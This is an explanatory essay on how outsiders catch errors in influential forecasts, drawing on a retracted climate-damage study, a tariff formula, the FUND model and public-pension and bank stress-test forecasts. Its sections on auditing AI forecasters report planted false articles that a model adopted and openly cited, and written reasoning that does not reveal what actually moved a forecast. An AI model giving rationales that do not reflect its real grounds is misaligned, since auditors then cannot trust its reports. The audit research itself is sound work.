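The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, put the paper's damage function into the scenarios it publishes for assessing climate risk. A damage function is an equation that converts changes in climate into lost output. NGFS (2024) reported that the new function raised its estimates of losses from gradual climate change by a factor of two to four. Projected global GDP losses in 2050 rose from 2–5% to 7–15% across its scenarios.

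Outsiders could obtain everything they needed. *Data and code for "The economic commitment of climate change"* (Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, 2024), which totals 3.8 gigabytes, went online in January, almost three months before the paper appeared.

Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang did a simple reanalysis, removing one country at a time and estimating the model again. According to the Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error*, removing any country except Uzbekistan made only a slight difference. Without Uzbekistan, the loss by 2050 fell from 19% to 6%, and the loss by 2100 from 62% to 23%. In the data, Uzbekistan's GDP dropped by almost 90% in 2000, and in some regions it rose by more than 90% in 2010. According to World Bank figures, the country's annual growth over 40 years was between −0.2% and 7.7%.

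PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces the false collapse to a currency conversion. The figures for 1995 to 1999 used market exchange rates instead of purchasing power parity, which adjusts for differences in prices. The figures from 2000 onwards came from a different source, and the switch between the two looked like an economic collapse. A few such points can dominate a large dataset because ordinary regression minimises the sum of squared errors. Missing one observation by 90 percentage points adds as much to that sum as missing 324 observations by 5 points each.

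#### How much information the regions contain

Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, made a separate criticism that would apply even if every figure were right. Kotz and colleagues had divided countries into regions, about 20 per country on average, which gave them roughly ten times as many observations as a study of whole countries. They estimated uncertainty as if the regions were independent, but regions in the same country tend to boom and slump together. Schötz used the study's public code to compute the residuals, the part of growth that the model does not explain, and found an average correlation of 0.65 between regions in the same country.

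A textbook formula shows how much correlation between regions can matter. If n observations all have correlation ρ with one another, their average is only as precise as the average of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent observations. With a correlation of 0.65, 20 regions are therefore equivalent to 20 ÷ 13.35, or about 1.5, independent ones. The effect on a regression also depends on how similar the regions' weather is, so the formula only illustrates how large the problem can be.

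Schötz therefore recalculated the uncertainty in the full model, allowing for correlation within countries. Annual mean temperature, the paper's most important predictor, no longer had any statistically significant coefficient. The damage from high and low emissions became distinguishable in 2049 in the original paper, but not before 2100 in the recalculation. The statistically insignificant results mean that these data can't establish how large the damage is, not that it is zero.

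#### From discovery to retraction

Critics found the problems far faster than the journal published their findings. The political scientist Roger Pielke gives a timeline in *Too Big to Fail*. Schötz sent his comment to *Nature* three weeks after the paper appeared, and Bearpark's team sent theirs after five months. The journal published both in August 2025, some 15 and 11 months after it received them. It had added a public warning to the paper on November 6, 2024. Pielke, a severe critic of the paper, dates the NGFS scenarios to two days after that warning, but NGFS (2024) announced them on November 5, the day before. The central banks therefore could not have learned of the problem from the warning before the announcement, but they could have found it by running the check themselves.

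The authors accepted both criticisms. They corrected the Uzbek data, dropped growth rates that spanned two data sources, added a control for economic trends unrelated to climate, and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 kilometres apart. The estimated loss by 2050 fell only from 19% to 17%, while its likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) states that mid-century damage would cost about five times as much as limiting warming to 2°C, down from six times.

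In the Daily Herald report, Hsiang objects that scientists shouldn't alter an experiment to reach the result they want, and calls the approach "antithetical to the scientific method". His 6% and the authors' 17% measure different things, and neither isolates the effect of the data error. Hsiang's team kept the model but discarded a whole country, including its good data. The authors repaired the data but also changed the model, after they had learned what the error did to their result.

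Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision had not resolved his objection either, because regions can share an economy without being close together. The authors replied through PIK (2025) that correlation decays with distance, and that they also report ranges based on other cut-offs and on grouping regions by country. But in Schötz's analysis of the original model, regions in the same country had a correlation of 0.65 when less than 1,000 kilometres apart and 0.66 when further apart. Correlation fell with distance only between regions in different countries, from 0.17 to −0.02. A 500-kilometre limit would treat Moscow and Vladivostok as independent, although Russian regions had an average correlation of 0.74. The residuals of the revised model may behave differently.

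The authors retracted the paper on December 3, 2025, almost 20 months after publication. The notice describes the changes as "too substantial for a correction". The authors and PIK take full responsibility, thank the critics by name and promise to submit a new version (PIK, *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change*, 2025). Kotz told the Associated Press that the heart of the study was unchanged (St. John, *Researchers slightly lower study's estimate of drop in global income*, 2025).

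NGFS (2025) told users to bear the retraction in mind when using the scenarios. It had posted a disclaimer in August and promised an updated method for the next edition, due at the end of 2026. The scenarios therefore remained available with a damage function whose source had been retracted.

### A tariff formula and a division by zero

Some errors are visible in a formula, without anyone having to run or rebuild a model. On April 2, 2025, President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on most US trading partners. James Surowiecki, a journalist, noticed the same evening that the rates attributed to other countries equalled the US trade deficit with each country divided by US imports from it. A White House spokesman, Kush Desai, denied this and pointed to a formula from the Office of the US Trade Representative, which the office explained in *Reciprocal Tariff Calculations* (2025):

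tariff = trade deficit ÷ (ε × φ × imports)

ε measures how strongly imports respond to their price, and φ measures how much a tariff raises that price. The office set ε at 4 and φ at 0.25, so their product is 1 and they cancel out, which means Surowiecki was right. The formula contains a causal forecast because the tariff it produces is supposed to balance trade with that country. The administration then halved that tariff and set a minimum of 10%.

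Two days after the announcement, Kevin Corinth and Stan Veuger, economists at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, identified an error in φ. The trade office had cited research by Alberto Cavallo and colleagues on earlier tariffs against China, which found that shop prices rose by much less than the tariff but the prices importers paid rose by almost the full amount. The formula concerns import prices, so Corinth and Veuger argued for a value of 0.945. The product of the two elasticities then becomes 3.78, and the calculated tariffs fall to about a quarter. Vietnam's 46% would have been about 12%, and most countries would have faced only the 10% minimum. Brent Neiman, one of Cavallo's co-authors, publicly agreed that the office had misused their results.

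On April 9 the administration suspended most of the higher rates for 90 days, but it cited other countries' willingness to negotiate, not a mistake in the calculation. Correcting φ would not have made the formula sound, because it would still have attributed every bilateral trade deficit to unfair barriers. Most economists, including Corinth and Veuger, reject that assumption.

The other case concerns FUND, a model of the economic damage from climate change that Richard Tol created and developed with David Anthoff. The US government used FUND and two other models for its 2010 estimate of the social cost of carbon, the damage done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Federal agencies use the social cost of carbon to weigh the costs and benefits of regulations. FUND's code was public. Frank Ackerman and Charles Munitz examined the model's damage estimates sector by sector in *Climate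 damages in the FUND model* (2012) and found that its agriculture equation could divide by zero.

The equation describes a curve in which moderate warming helps farming and further warming harms it. The curve starts at zero, peaks at an optimum temperature, and must match a known effect at some benchmark level of warming. Because the curve is symmetrical, it returns to zero at exactly twice the optimum. For example, if the benchmark is 3°C and the optimum is 1.5°C, the curve has to be zero at 3°C and can't match any other effect there, so solving for its steepness means dividing by zero.

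The problem doesn't arise when the optimum is fixed away from the critical value. But analysts ran FUND thousands of times with randomly drawn parameters to represent uncertainty, and some draws put the optimum close to that value. The model then divided by a tiny number and produced enormous gains or losses. If the optimum follows a normal distribution, the average over such draws has no finite expected value, so running the model more often doesn't make the average converge. The size of the error is also hard to state because it depends on which draws fall near the critical value. Anthoff and Tol disputed the critique in the same journal, and later versions of FUND revised the agricultural component.

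### The errors that nobody caught

We know about these errors because somebody caught them, so the cases can't show what share of errors outsiders catch. If outsiders found material errors in five influential models, the list of known cases would look the same whether six such models had errors or a hundred did.

The known cases are also not a random sample, because surprising results attract more scrutiny. One of *Nature*'s reviewers admitted to having "a hard time in believing the results" of the paper projecting climate losses before approving it. If the faulty Uzbek data had moved the estimate towards those of earlier studies instead of away from them, fewer people would probably have looked for errors. Prominent results also attract more scrutiny, since few economists would spend months checking a projection that no government had used.

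Authors who share more of their data and code also expose more of their mistakes. Bearpark's team found the Uzbek error within five months of publication because Kotz and colleagues had posted all their data and code, whereas the missing rows in Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet stayed hidden for three years. A ministry that releases only its conclusions might go decades without a known error, but that record would not be evidence of the quality of its models.

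Outsiders also find some kinds of error more easily than others. Anyone who opens the spreadsheet can see a missing row, and a country with impossible growth stands out once someone removes it from the data. These checks don't reveal a plausible but false assumption. In the Social Security case, the critics could prove that the program had a bug, but they could only argue about what workers expected.

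Two independent searches of the same model can sometimes be used to estimate how many errors remain. Suppose one team finds ten errors and the other finds eight, including four that the first team also found. The second team caught four of the first team's ten, which suggests that it catches about 40% of the errors in the model. Its eight errors would then be 40% of a total of 20. The teams have found 14 between them, so about six remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations by marking and recapturing fish. The estimate is too low if some errors are harder for everyone to find, which is likely when both teams have the same training and use the same methods.

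Few economic models get even one thorough outside check. Checks that find no errors rarely make the news, so we don't know how many have been done and can't calculate how often they find errors. To measure how often replication succeeds, researchers have to choose papers regardless of whether they suspect errors, and report successes as well as failures.

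## Which parts of replication survive when nobody can rebuild the forecast

Economists now check published papers in bulk, whether or not anyone suspects an error. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur et al., 2026) covers 110 papers published in 12 leading journals in 2022 and 2023, 79 in economics and 31 in political science. Small teams of researchers, many of them at one-day events called replication games, reran the code and then tried reasonable alternatives to the authors' choices. Teams worked for 13 days on average. Only 3.6% of them picked a paper because they doubted its main results, so the sample is much less skewed towards bad papers than a collection of papers known for their errors.

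With the original data and code, the teams reproduced the published results about 85% of the time. But a rerun repeats any mistake in the code, and the teams found coding errors in about a quarter of the papers. Some errors didn't affect the conclusions, but others were serious, such as large numbers of duplicated observations or a main treatment variable mislabeled for many observations.

Of 2,695 reanalyses of statistically significant estimates, 72% gave a significant result in the same direction. A reanalysis counts as a failure even if the p-value only moves from 0.04 to 0.06, so the other 28% is not an error rate. The success rate was 64% when teams changed which observations to include, and 45% when they redefined the outcome variable. The median reanalysis gave an effect 99% as large as the published one.

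These results probably overstate how reproducible research in the field is. All 12 journals require authors to share data and code, and most employ an editor who checks that the code runs. Only about 30% of the papers came with raw data, so the teams often could not see mistakes made in preparing the data. More experienced teams also found fewer results that held up, which suggests that less experienced teams missed problems. Brodeur and colleagues say their sample might give an "optimistic upper bound" on reproducibility.

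A broader programme, covering papers published in 62 social science journals between 2009 and 2018, had worse results. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. Among the papers they tested, researchers precisely reproduced the results of 77% of those with both data and code, but 11% of those whose dataset they had to rebuild from public sources. Gay, Miske and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Reproducibility of the Social and Behavioural Sciences*, found higher reproducibility in economics and political science, in recent papers and in journals that require data sharing, and Brodeur's sample has all three advantages.

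### Eight ways to catch an error

Most of the activities that make up replication don't require rebuilding the model. Of the five economic cases above, only Feldstein's depended mainly on reconstruction. The other critics opened a spreadsheet, deleted a country from the data, or read a formula. The table lists eight ways outsiders catch errors and shows whether people could still use each one on a superhuman forecaster.

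| Mechanism | What it requires | Version for an AI forecast | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning | The same model and inputs | Running a frozen model many times on saved search results | Yes, if someone preserves both |
| Inspecting the data | The data, and a source to compare them with | Checking retrieved documents against primary sources | Yes for documents, hardly at all for training data |
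| Deleting one input | Cheap reruns | Removing a document and measuring how the probability moves | Yes |
| Changing the specification | Knowing which alternatives are reasonable | Changing the prompt, or the model that reads the documents | Partly: it finds choices that matter, not which choice is right |
| Reading the code | Code that people can follow | Reading stated reasons or internal activations | In a weaker form |
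| Independent reconstruction | Skill close to the forecaster's | Forecasting from the same evidence | No, for human teams |
| Noticing an implausible result | Expectations about as good as the forecast | Comparing the forecast with what experts expect | Only for gross errors |
| A critic with a motive and a channel for correction | Access, and someone who has to respond | The same | Yes, but the critic needs evidence from another mechanism |

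Reconstruction is the part of replication most clearly lost. It is also hard when ordinary economists did the original work, judging by the 11% figure, although vague descriptions may explain many of those failures. When the teams in Brodeur's project rewrote an analysis in different software, they found major differences in 3 of 23 attempts and minor ones in 10. Other AI systems might be able to reconstruct forecasts that people can't.

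### Rerunning an AI forecast

Rerunning an AI forecaster requires the same model, and companies regularly withdraw their models. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) examined 20,575 papers on language processing that used closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 34% of the papers relied on at least one model that its provider had shut down. Only 14% of the mentions of closed models gave an exact version. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that a provider withdrew four of the study's eight model variants a month after the measurements, so nobody can run the study again.

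Sharing code isn't enough to make a forecast replicable. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to replicate 18 studies that used commercial language models. Five were complete enough to run, and none of the five could be fully reproduced. A government that wants auditable forecasts would therefore have to require the provider to preserve the exact model, or use one with public weights and keep a copy. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that open weights make a stable version possible but don't guarantee it.

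The auditor also needs the search results. If an AI system made a forecast in June about an event in September, rerunning it in December with live search would turn up news of the outcome. Even before September, new articles would change the forecast for reasons unrelated to error. The forecaster has to save the text of every document it retrieved, along with the date.

The same model with the same documents can give different answers, even with the randomness in its choice of words switched off. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines reports that it sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times and got 80 different texts, although the model was set to always choose the most likely next word or word fragment. This happens because servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch affects the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore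 how it rounds them. A tiny difference can change one word, after which the texts diverge. With modified software, all 1,000 texts were identical, but in a speed test the improved version of that software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

How much this variation matters depends on the task. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) describes a model that made three forecasts from each of 6,075 survey responses. About 96% of the variance was between responses and only 4% between repeated calls, so the standard deviation across repeated calls was about a fifth of the overall standard deviation. Results were less stable when AI agents had to conduct a whole analysis. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), three leading models analysed the same simulated data three times each, and each model's three runs reached the same yes-or-no conclusion in 70% to 85% of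 cases. For a smaller open model, the figure was 45% in one condition and 15% in the other. A single rerun that disagrees with the published forecast is therefore weak evidence, and the auditor has to compare averages over many runs.

### Deleting a source document

In the climate study, removing Uzbekistan showed how much the result depended on one country. An auditor can test an AI forecaster the same way, by removing one document at a time. In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates by the end of June, and has saved the eight documents it retrieved. The auditor runs the frozen model 40 times on each version of the evidence.

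| Evidence given to the model | Average probability |
|---|---|
| All eight documents | 70% |
| All eight again, as a control | 71% |
| Without the central bank's last statement | 62% |
| Without a news article on inflation | 44% |
| Without any one of the other six | 68% to 72% |
| No documents | 48% |

If single runs have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, the difference between two averages of 40 runs has a standard error of 8 × √(2/40), or about 1.8 points. Chance alone would produce a difference of 5 points or more about once in 200 comparisons. With eight deletions to test, the chance of at least one such false alarm is about 4%. With only three runs per version, the standard error would be 6.5 points, and a 5-point shift could easily be due to chance.

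Two documents clearly affect the forecast, which isn't an error in itself, since a central bank's statement should affect a forecast of what the bank will do. The auditor then checks both documents against primary sources and finds that the news article gives inflation as 2.1%, while the statistics office published 3.1%. When the auditor corrects that figure and changes nothing else, the model's average falls to 41%. The auditor has found a material error and can demonstrate it to anyone with access to the model, without being able to forecast interest rates.

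Correcting the document is a better test than deleting it, because deletion also removes what the document got right. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) proposes a similar method for AI systems that analyse scientific data. The evaluator changes the data in several ways and checks that the answer changes when it should and only then. One run can't establish that an answer came from the data, because that claim is about what the system would have answered if the data had been different.

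Deleting one article at a time can miss an error that appears twice. If two of the eight articles repeat the false inflation figure, removing either one may change nothing. The auditor would have to try all 28 pairs, or all 255 possible combinations of deleted articles, which would take 10,200 runs at 40 runs per combination. That may be practical for eight articles but not for hundreds. Economists face the same difficulty with large datasets. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) gives a way to search automatically for small groups of influential observations. It found that removing less than 1% of the sample could reverse certain results from high-profile economics studies.

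The forecast may also rest on what the model learned in training. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) treats it as a sign of such reliance when a verdict stays the same after all the evidence is removed. If the interest rate forecast had stayed at 70% with no documents, the auditor would have had nothing left to delete and no particular source to check.

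*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reports deletion tests on a real but small forecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model from Eternis, a company where some of the team work. For each question, the model reads news articles, writes out its reasoning, and gives a short answer with a probability that the answer is right. The team removed one article at a time from 354 questions, making 1,303 deletions, and averaged three runs for each. In 460 cases, or 35%, the stated probability moved by more than five percentage points.

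They also planted a false article in each of 489 questions. The model adopted the misleading evidence and openly cited it in 81% of the questions, and it mentioned the article but resisted it in another 15%. The team concluded that the model treats any plausible article as strong evidence, whatever its quality. They found this general fault without waiting for any of the questions to resolve.

### Changing how the forecaster works

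An AI forecaster's specification includes its prompt, search method and the model that judges the evidence, and auditors can change each separately. *AlphaBet* (2026), which describes a forecasting agent trained by reinforcement learning, saved four sets of search results from the original model and four from the trained agent for each of 797 dated questions. Four different models then read each set and could not search for more. Differences between models' forecasts from the same documents come from judgment, while differences between one model's forecasts from different documents come from the search.

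*AlphaBet* scored the results against known outcomes, so it could determine which combination was more accurate. Without outcomes, an auditor can find only where the forecasts differ. Suppose the original model forecasts 70% from the documents and a weaker model forecasts 50%. The original may have made a mistake, or it may have used something in the documents that the weaker model missed.

Human analysts also disagree when they work from the same evidence. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, at least five researchers independently reanalysed the data behind one claim for each of 100 studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave nearly the same number as the original, though 74% reached the same conclusion. Economists can argue about which specification is better, but past scores may be the only grounds for choosing between two neural networks or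 two wordings of a prompt.

### Reading reasons and activations

Auditors can find errors by reading a program because the computer carries out what is written. When Ackerman and Munitz found a possible division by zero in FUND's agriculture equation, they knew the model would perform it. But auditors can't assume that an AI forecaster's written reasoning describes how it made the forecast. They can read the code around the model, but most of the judgment takes place in a network with billions of learned numbers, and the written reasoning is part of that network's output.

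Sarfati and colleagues compared the reasoning before and after each deletion. In 107 of the 460 cases where the probability clearly moved, or 23%, the reasoning changed no more than it normally did between runs, so a reader would have had no sign that the deleted article mattered. The 23% may be too high, because averages of three runs are noisy and some of the 460 shifts may be chance. The team also measured changes in wording, which could miss a change in one decisive sentence. But changed wording in the other 77% doesn't prove that the reasoning named the right cause.

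The written reasoning may also come too late to explain much about the forecast. When the team made a larger Eternis model answer without reasoning, it gave its usual answer on 67% of the test questions, with nearly the same confidence. Letting it reason first raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. This model's forecast is largely settled before it writes its argument.

Evidence on other models is mixed. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes how the long working and the shorter final answer of open-weight reasoning models differ in how faithfully they reflect the model's reasoning, so an auditor should ask for both. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) cites a broad 2025 evaluation that found the reasoning of frontier models fairly easy to monitor, but notes that stress tests have mostly used explicit influences. An article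 that shifts a forecast by ten percentage points is a subtler influence than an instruction to cheat.

#### Making the arithmetic explicit

Developers can also require the forecaster to calculate its probability in stated steps. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, built a system that starts from a base probability, converts it to odds, and multiplies the odds by a number for each piece of evidence. A base probability of 40% is odds of 0.67. If one piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 1.5 and another by 1.2, the odds become 1.2, which is a forecast of 55%. Anyone can check the arithmetic, or replace the 1.5 with 1 to see what the forecast would be without that evidence.

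The method made forecasts more accurate in the team's tests, as well as more open. It also exposed faults in the forecasts on stock price questions. A language model compared each factor with what later happened and judged that 73% pointed in the right direction. Only about half of the forecasts included news of a ceasefire involving Iran as a factor, although it was a dominant cause of the market's rise and often appeared in the search summaries.

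The final multiplication does produce the forecast, unlike a rationale that plays no part in the result. But the model still chooses the 1.5, and nobody can see how. It might settle on a final probability first and then choose multipliers that produce it. Deleting the evidence behind a multiplier would help test for this, because the forecast should then move by roughly the stated amount.

#### Looking inside the network

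Auditors with access to a model's weights can examine its activations, the numbers its internal units produce. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read the activations and estimate whether the model's answer will prove correct. When the team deleted or planted articles, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 84% of cases, and in 79% of the 107 cases where the reasoning hadn't changed.

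The probe adds little to a deletion test, because the auditor can already see the forecast change. It is more useful as a second opinion on a single forecast. When the Eternis model stated a probability of about 93%, it was right only 70% of the time. The probe's average calibration error was about half that of the stated probabilities (0.044 against 0.093). An auditor could use a gap between the probe's estimate and the stated probability to pick out forecasts to examine more closely.

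But a probe doesn't explain what is wrong, and it has to learn from questions whose answers are known. On questions from Al Jazeera's news coverage, which differed from its training questions, the probe's calibration error rose to 0.140, still lower than the model's own 0.178. The rise is a reason not to rely on probes for forecasts about 2060, where no similar question has an answer yet. The team included staff of Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpreting neural networks, so independent tests would be valuable.

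### When surprise stops being a warning

People can predict fairly well which research findings will hold up in new data. In the programme that the Center for Open Science describes, two methods of collecting human judgments were right 76% and 78% of the time. Even people without a psychology doctorate do better than chance. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 of them judged 27 high-profile findings and were right 59% of the time, or 67% when they learned how strong the original evidence was.

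An implausible result is a useful warning as long as the person judging it knows about as much as the person who produced it. Suppose an AI forecaster predicts that a payroll tax cut will raise employment by 0.4%, and an economist expects no effect. If their errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, and there is no other information, the forecaster's expected share of the gap is

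forecaster's error variance ÷ (forecaster's error variance + economist's error variance)

If the forecaster and the economist are equally accurate, the forecaster's share is one half, so the best guess is that the forecast is 0.2 points too high. If the economist's typical error is three times the forecaster's, the economist's variance is nine times as large and the forecaster's share is one tenth. The best guess then becomes 0.36%, and the economist's surprise gives little reason to investigate. A superhuman forecaster is valuable mainly when it disagrees with experts, so a government that rejected every surprising forecast would have little use for one.

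The formula assumes that the forecaster has no rare, enormous errors. A corrupted data series could cause one, but a forecast that the tax cut would double employment should still alarm everyone. Moderate errors are more dangerous because they are harder to notice. The faulty climate projection was about three times as large as earlier estimates. That was suspicious coming from a group of economists, but people might have taken it for an insight if it had come from a system with a superb record.

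Implausible inputs remain easier to catch than implausible forecasts. An auditor who cannot predict the world economy can still use records from the period to confirm that Uzbekistan's economy did not collapse in 2000. Auditors of a superhuman forecaster would therefore do better to check the facts it used than to ask whether its conclusion seems right.

### Critics and the people who must answer them

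Replication also requires people who want to check the work. Brodeur's project belongs to the Institute for Replication, which by late 2025 had held 80 replication games with more than 3,500 researchers. The institute sends each report to the paper's authors before publishing it. About 95% of the authors it contacted responded, and around two-thirds of the replication teams said the exchange improved their report, often because the authors clarified a variable or supplied data. Some disagreement remained for only 23% of the papers.

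Most policies have opponents, so many people would want to challenge AI forecasts. They would need a right to run the frozen model, money for thousands of runs, and an official who had to reply. They would also lack the help that authors give to people replicating their papers, because the company's engineers may know no better than the critics why the system answered 70%. If critics merely found the forecast hard to believe, the system's track record would probably outweigh their doubts. They could make their case without a track record of their own if they found a false inflation figure in a saved article and showed that correcting it lowered the forecast from 70% to 41%.

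## Official forecasts that outsiders already could not rebuild

Long before AI, governments relied on forecasts that no outsider could rebuild. Some forecasters keep their data or methods secret, and outsiders could rebuild their forecasts if these were published. Other forecasts depend partly on judgment that nobody can write down as a procedure, so outsiders couldn't rebuild them even if the forecasters published everything they had. A superhuman forecaster would have this second problem in an extreme form. A company could easily claim that its forecast is impossible to rebuild when it is only keeping the method secret, so it helps to distinguish the two problems in forecasts that people made.

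### The Social Security actuaries

Leimer and Lesnoy, who found the bug in Feldstein's program, worked for the US Social Security Administration. Outsiders couldn't check that agency's own forecasts in the same way. Each year its actuaries project the finances of the public pension system, and Congress uses the projections to debate taxes and benefits. *Systematic Bias and Nontransparency in US Social Security Administration Forecasts* (Kashin, King and Soneji, 2015) reports that the actuaries withheld much of their data and procedures, even from other parts of the agency. Outsiders could at best try to reverse-engineer the results. The Congressional Budget Office made its own solvency forecasts, and the agency's chief actuary testified about the differences (Goss, 2016, *Social Security's Solvency Challenge*). But according to Kashin and colleagues, the budget office took its population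 forecasts from the actuaries, so an error in those would have affected both agencies' solvency forecasts.

Kashin and colleagues ran their main test without the model. They collected the central forecasts from the system's annual reports, starting in 1978 for finances and 1982 for life expectancy, and subtracted the observed outcome from each one. The agency had been forecasting since 1942, but nobody had published a systematic comparison of this kind.

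The financial forecasts were about right on average until around 2000. After that, they increasingly made the pension funds look healthier than they turned out to be. Errors about life expectancy contributed, because retirees who live longer than expected draw more benefits. The 2005 report forecast that men's remaining life expectancy at age 65 in 2010 would be 16.6 years, but the actual figure was 17.9. The actuaries also published low-cost and high-cost scenarios, which together served as a range of uncertainty. Of the 29 ranges they gave for that quantity, only one contained the true value.

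Forecasts of births had a similar fault. The 2010 report overestimated births in 2010 by about 315,000, or 8%, which made the future workforce look larger. Forecasts of legal immigration were much better because Congress largely sets its level, leaving the actuaries less to judge for themselves.

The recession of 2007 to 2009 doesn't explain the errors in the life expectancy forecasts. Death rates tend to fall when unemployment rises, and Kashin and colleagues estimated that the recession lowered them by about 2.3%. The forecasting errors for 2010 were equivalent to a fall in death rates of 5.2% for men and 7.6% for women. The agency had also been underestimating life expectancy for years before the recession began.

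The 1.3-year error in the 2005 report meant about 151,000 more male beneficiaries in 2010 than expected. At roughly $13,000 a year each, they would have cost about $2 billion, or 0.3% of that year's $712.5 billion in spending. But costs from mortality errors rose almost in a straight line the further ahead the actuaries forecast. This regularity suggests that they could have used available information to forecast better.

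#### Errors in the effects of reforms

The actuaries also estimate how proposed laws would change the system's finances. Kashin and colleagues compared 110 of these estimates with the errors in the ordinary forecasts. In 42% of cases the estimated effect was smaller than the average forecasting error since 2000, and in 95% it was smaller than the largest. They treat the ordinary error as a lower bound on the uncertainty about a proposal's effect.

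The actuaries' record of forecasting errors is a reason to doubt some of their estimates of a reform's effect, but it doesn't measure how wrong those estimates are. An error common to two projections can cancel when one is subtracted from the other. Suppose the actuaries project costs of 14% of taxable payroll under current law and 14.04% under a reform, and the true figures are 15% and 15.04%. Both projections are one percentage point too low, but the estimated effect of 0.04 points is right. Errors don't always cancel, however. An increase in benefits for people over 85 would cost more than estimated if more people than expected reached that age.

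#### The actuaries' reply

King and Soneji had argued in the *New York Times* that the official method neglected the effects of smoking and obesity on death rates. The actuaries answered them in January 2013, two years before the comparison appeared. Goss, Wade and colleagues (2013) defended the method in *The Nature and Evolution of Social Security Projection Methodologies*. In a passage that the think tank CBPP quotes, the actuaries say that past death rates already reflect smoking and obesity, so adding separate effects "double counts" them.

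This is a serious objection to King and Soneji's alternative forecast, but it doesn't apply to the later comparison with outcomes, which uses no alternative forecast. Writing for the Mercatus Center, a trustee who was serving when the 2015 articles came out called the critique "unusually rigorous and thoughtful" but maintained that the annual reports mostly served the public well. Both judgments can be right, because a forecast can be useful and still have a bias that needs correcting.

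#### What the comparison could not find

The comparison was slow partly because final mortality data take three or four years to arrive. Nobody could fully score a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 until about 2013. But the one-year cost forecasts went wrong in the same direction as the ten-year ones, so someone who scored every report as data came in might have noticed the problem years before 2015, although it takes many outcomes to tell a bias from bad luck.

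The comparison also could not show what caused the bias. Kashin and colleagues suggest several causes. The method required 210 separate judgments about how fast death rates would fall, a number the agency later cut to 150. The actuaries also seem to have disregarded outside advisers who recommended assuming faster gains in life expectancy, and death rates did start falling faster after about 2000. A companion paper, *Explaining Systematic Bias and Nontransparency in U.S. Social Security Administration Forecasts* (Kashin, King and Soneji, 2015), draws on interviews with people involved in the forecasts and concludes that the actuaries, while resisting political pressure, had also closed themselves off from information they needed.

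The interviews make this story plausible, but they can't show how much of the error came from each cause. Company pension plans commonly measure this by splitting the gap between projected and actual results among their assumptions, such as interest rates. In a second Mercatus Center paper, Mark Warshawsky notes that Social Security did not do this.

It is hard to know whether a bias will continue without knowing its cause. US life expectancy at birth was almost the same in 2019 as in 2010, so anyone who had corrected for the errors of the 2000s by projecting further rapid gains would have overestimated how long Americans would live.

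#### What disclosure would have cured

King (2016), in *Discovering and Explaining Systematic Bias and Nontransparency*, argues that the agency could publish most of the data and code it withholds, but that its informal methods, such as having committees choose large numbers of adjustable parameters, are impossible to share.

By not publishing all 150 judgments about death rates, the agency prevented several kinds of audit. With the full list, an outsider could rerun the forecast and change one judgment to see how much the pension fund's finances moved. The outsider could also compare each assumed rate with recent deaths to find the ones that looked too pessimistic or too optimistic, all without knowing how the committee arrived at its numbers. Even then, the outsider couldn't derive the same 150 numbers from the same evidence, because there is no procedure to follow.

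### Bank stress tests and the case for secrecy

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had a better reason for secrecy. Every year it invents a severe recession and uses models to estimate how much each large bank would lose in it. A bank with larger projected losses must have more capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses. These forecasts are conditional on a recession that almost never happens, so outsiders can't score them as Kashin and colleagues scored the pension forecasts.

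Banking and business groups sued the Fed in December 2024. They complained that its opaque models made capital requirements volatile (Hintze, 2026). The Fed had announced that month that it would modify its stress tests, and the two sides agreed to pause the case while it prepared to disclose its models, according to PwC's *Our Take* (2025). In October 2025 the Fed published the models and proposed to seek comments every year on the scenarios and on material model changes. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, supported the change but was disappointed that it had taken a lawsuit, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). The Fed adopted the final rules in September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

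Michael Barr, a Fed governor, cast the only vote against. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), he had predicted that banks would buy riskier assets wherever the published models underestimated the risk. He had also warned that banks might use temporary hedges that reduce losses in the test but would be unrealistic to maintain in a crisis.

Suppose the model projects that hotel loans would lose 6% in a recession and office loans 10%, but both would actually lose 8%. A bank that divides its lending equally between them has a projected loss of 8%, which is correct because the two errors cancel. If the bank reads the published model and moves all its lending into hotels, its projected loss falls to 6% while its true loss stays at 8%. Publishing the model has therefore made its forecast for this bank wrong. If every bank does the same, the whole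 system depends on hotels, and a fall in tourism could cause losses well above 8%.

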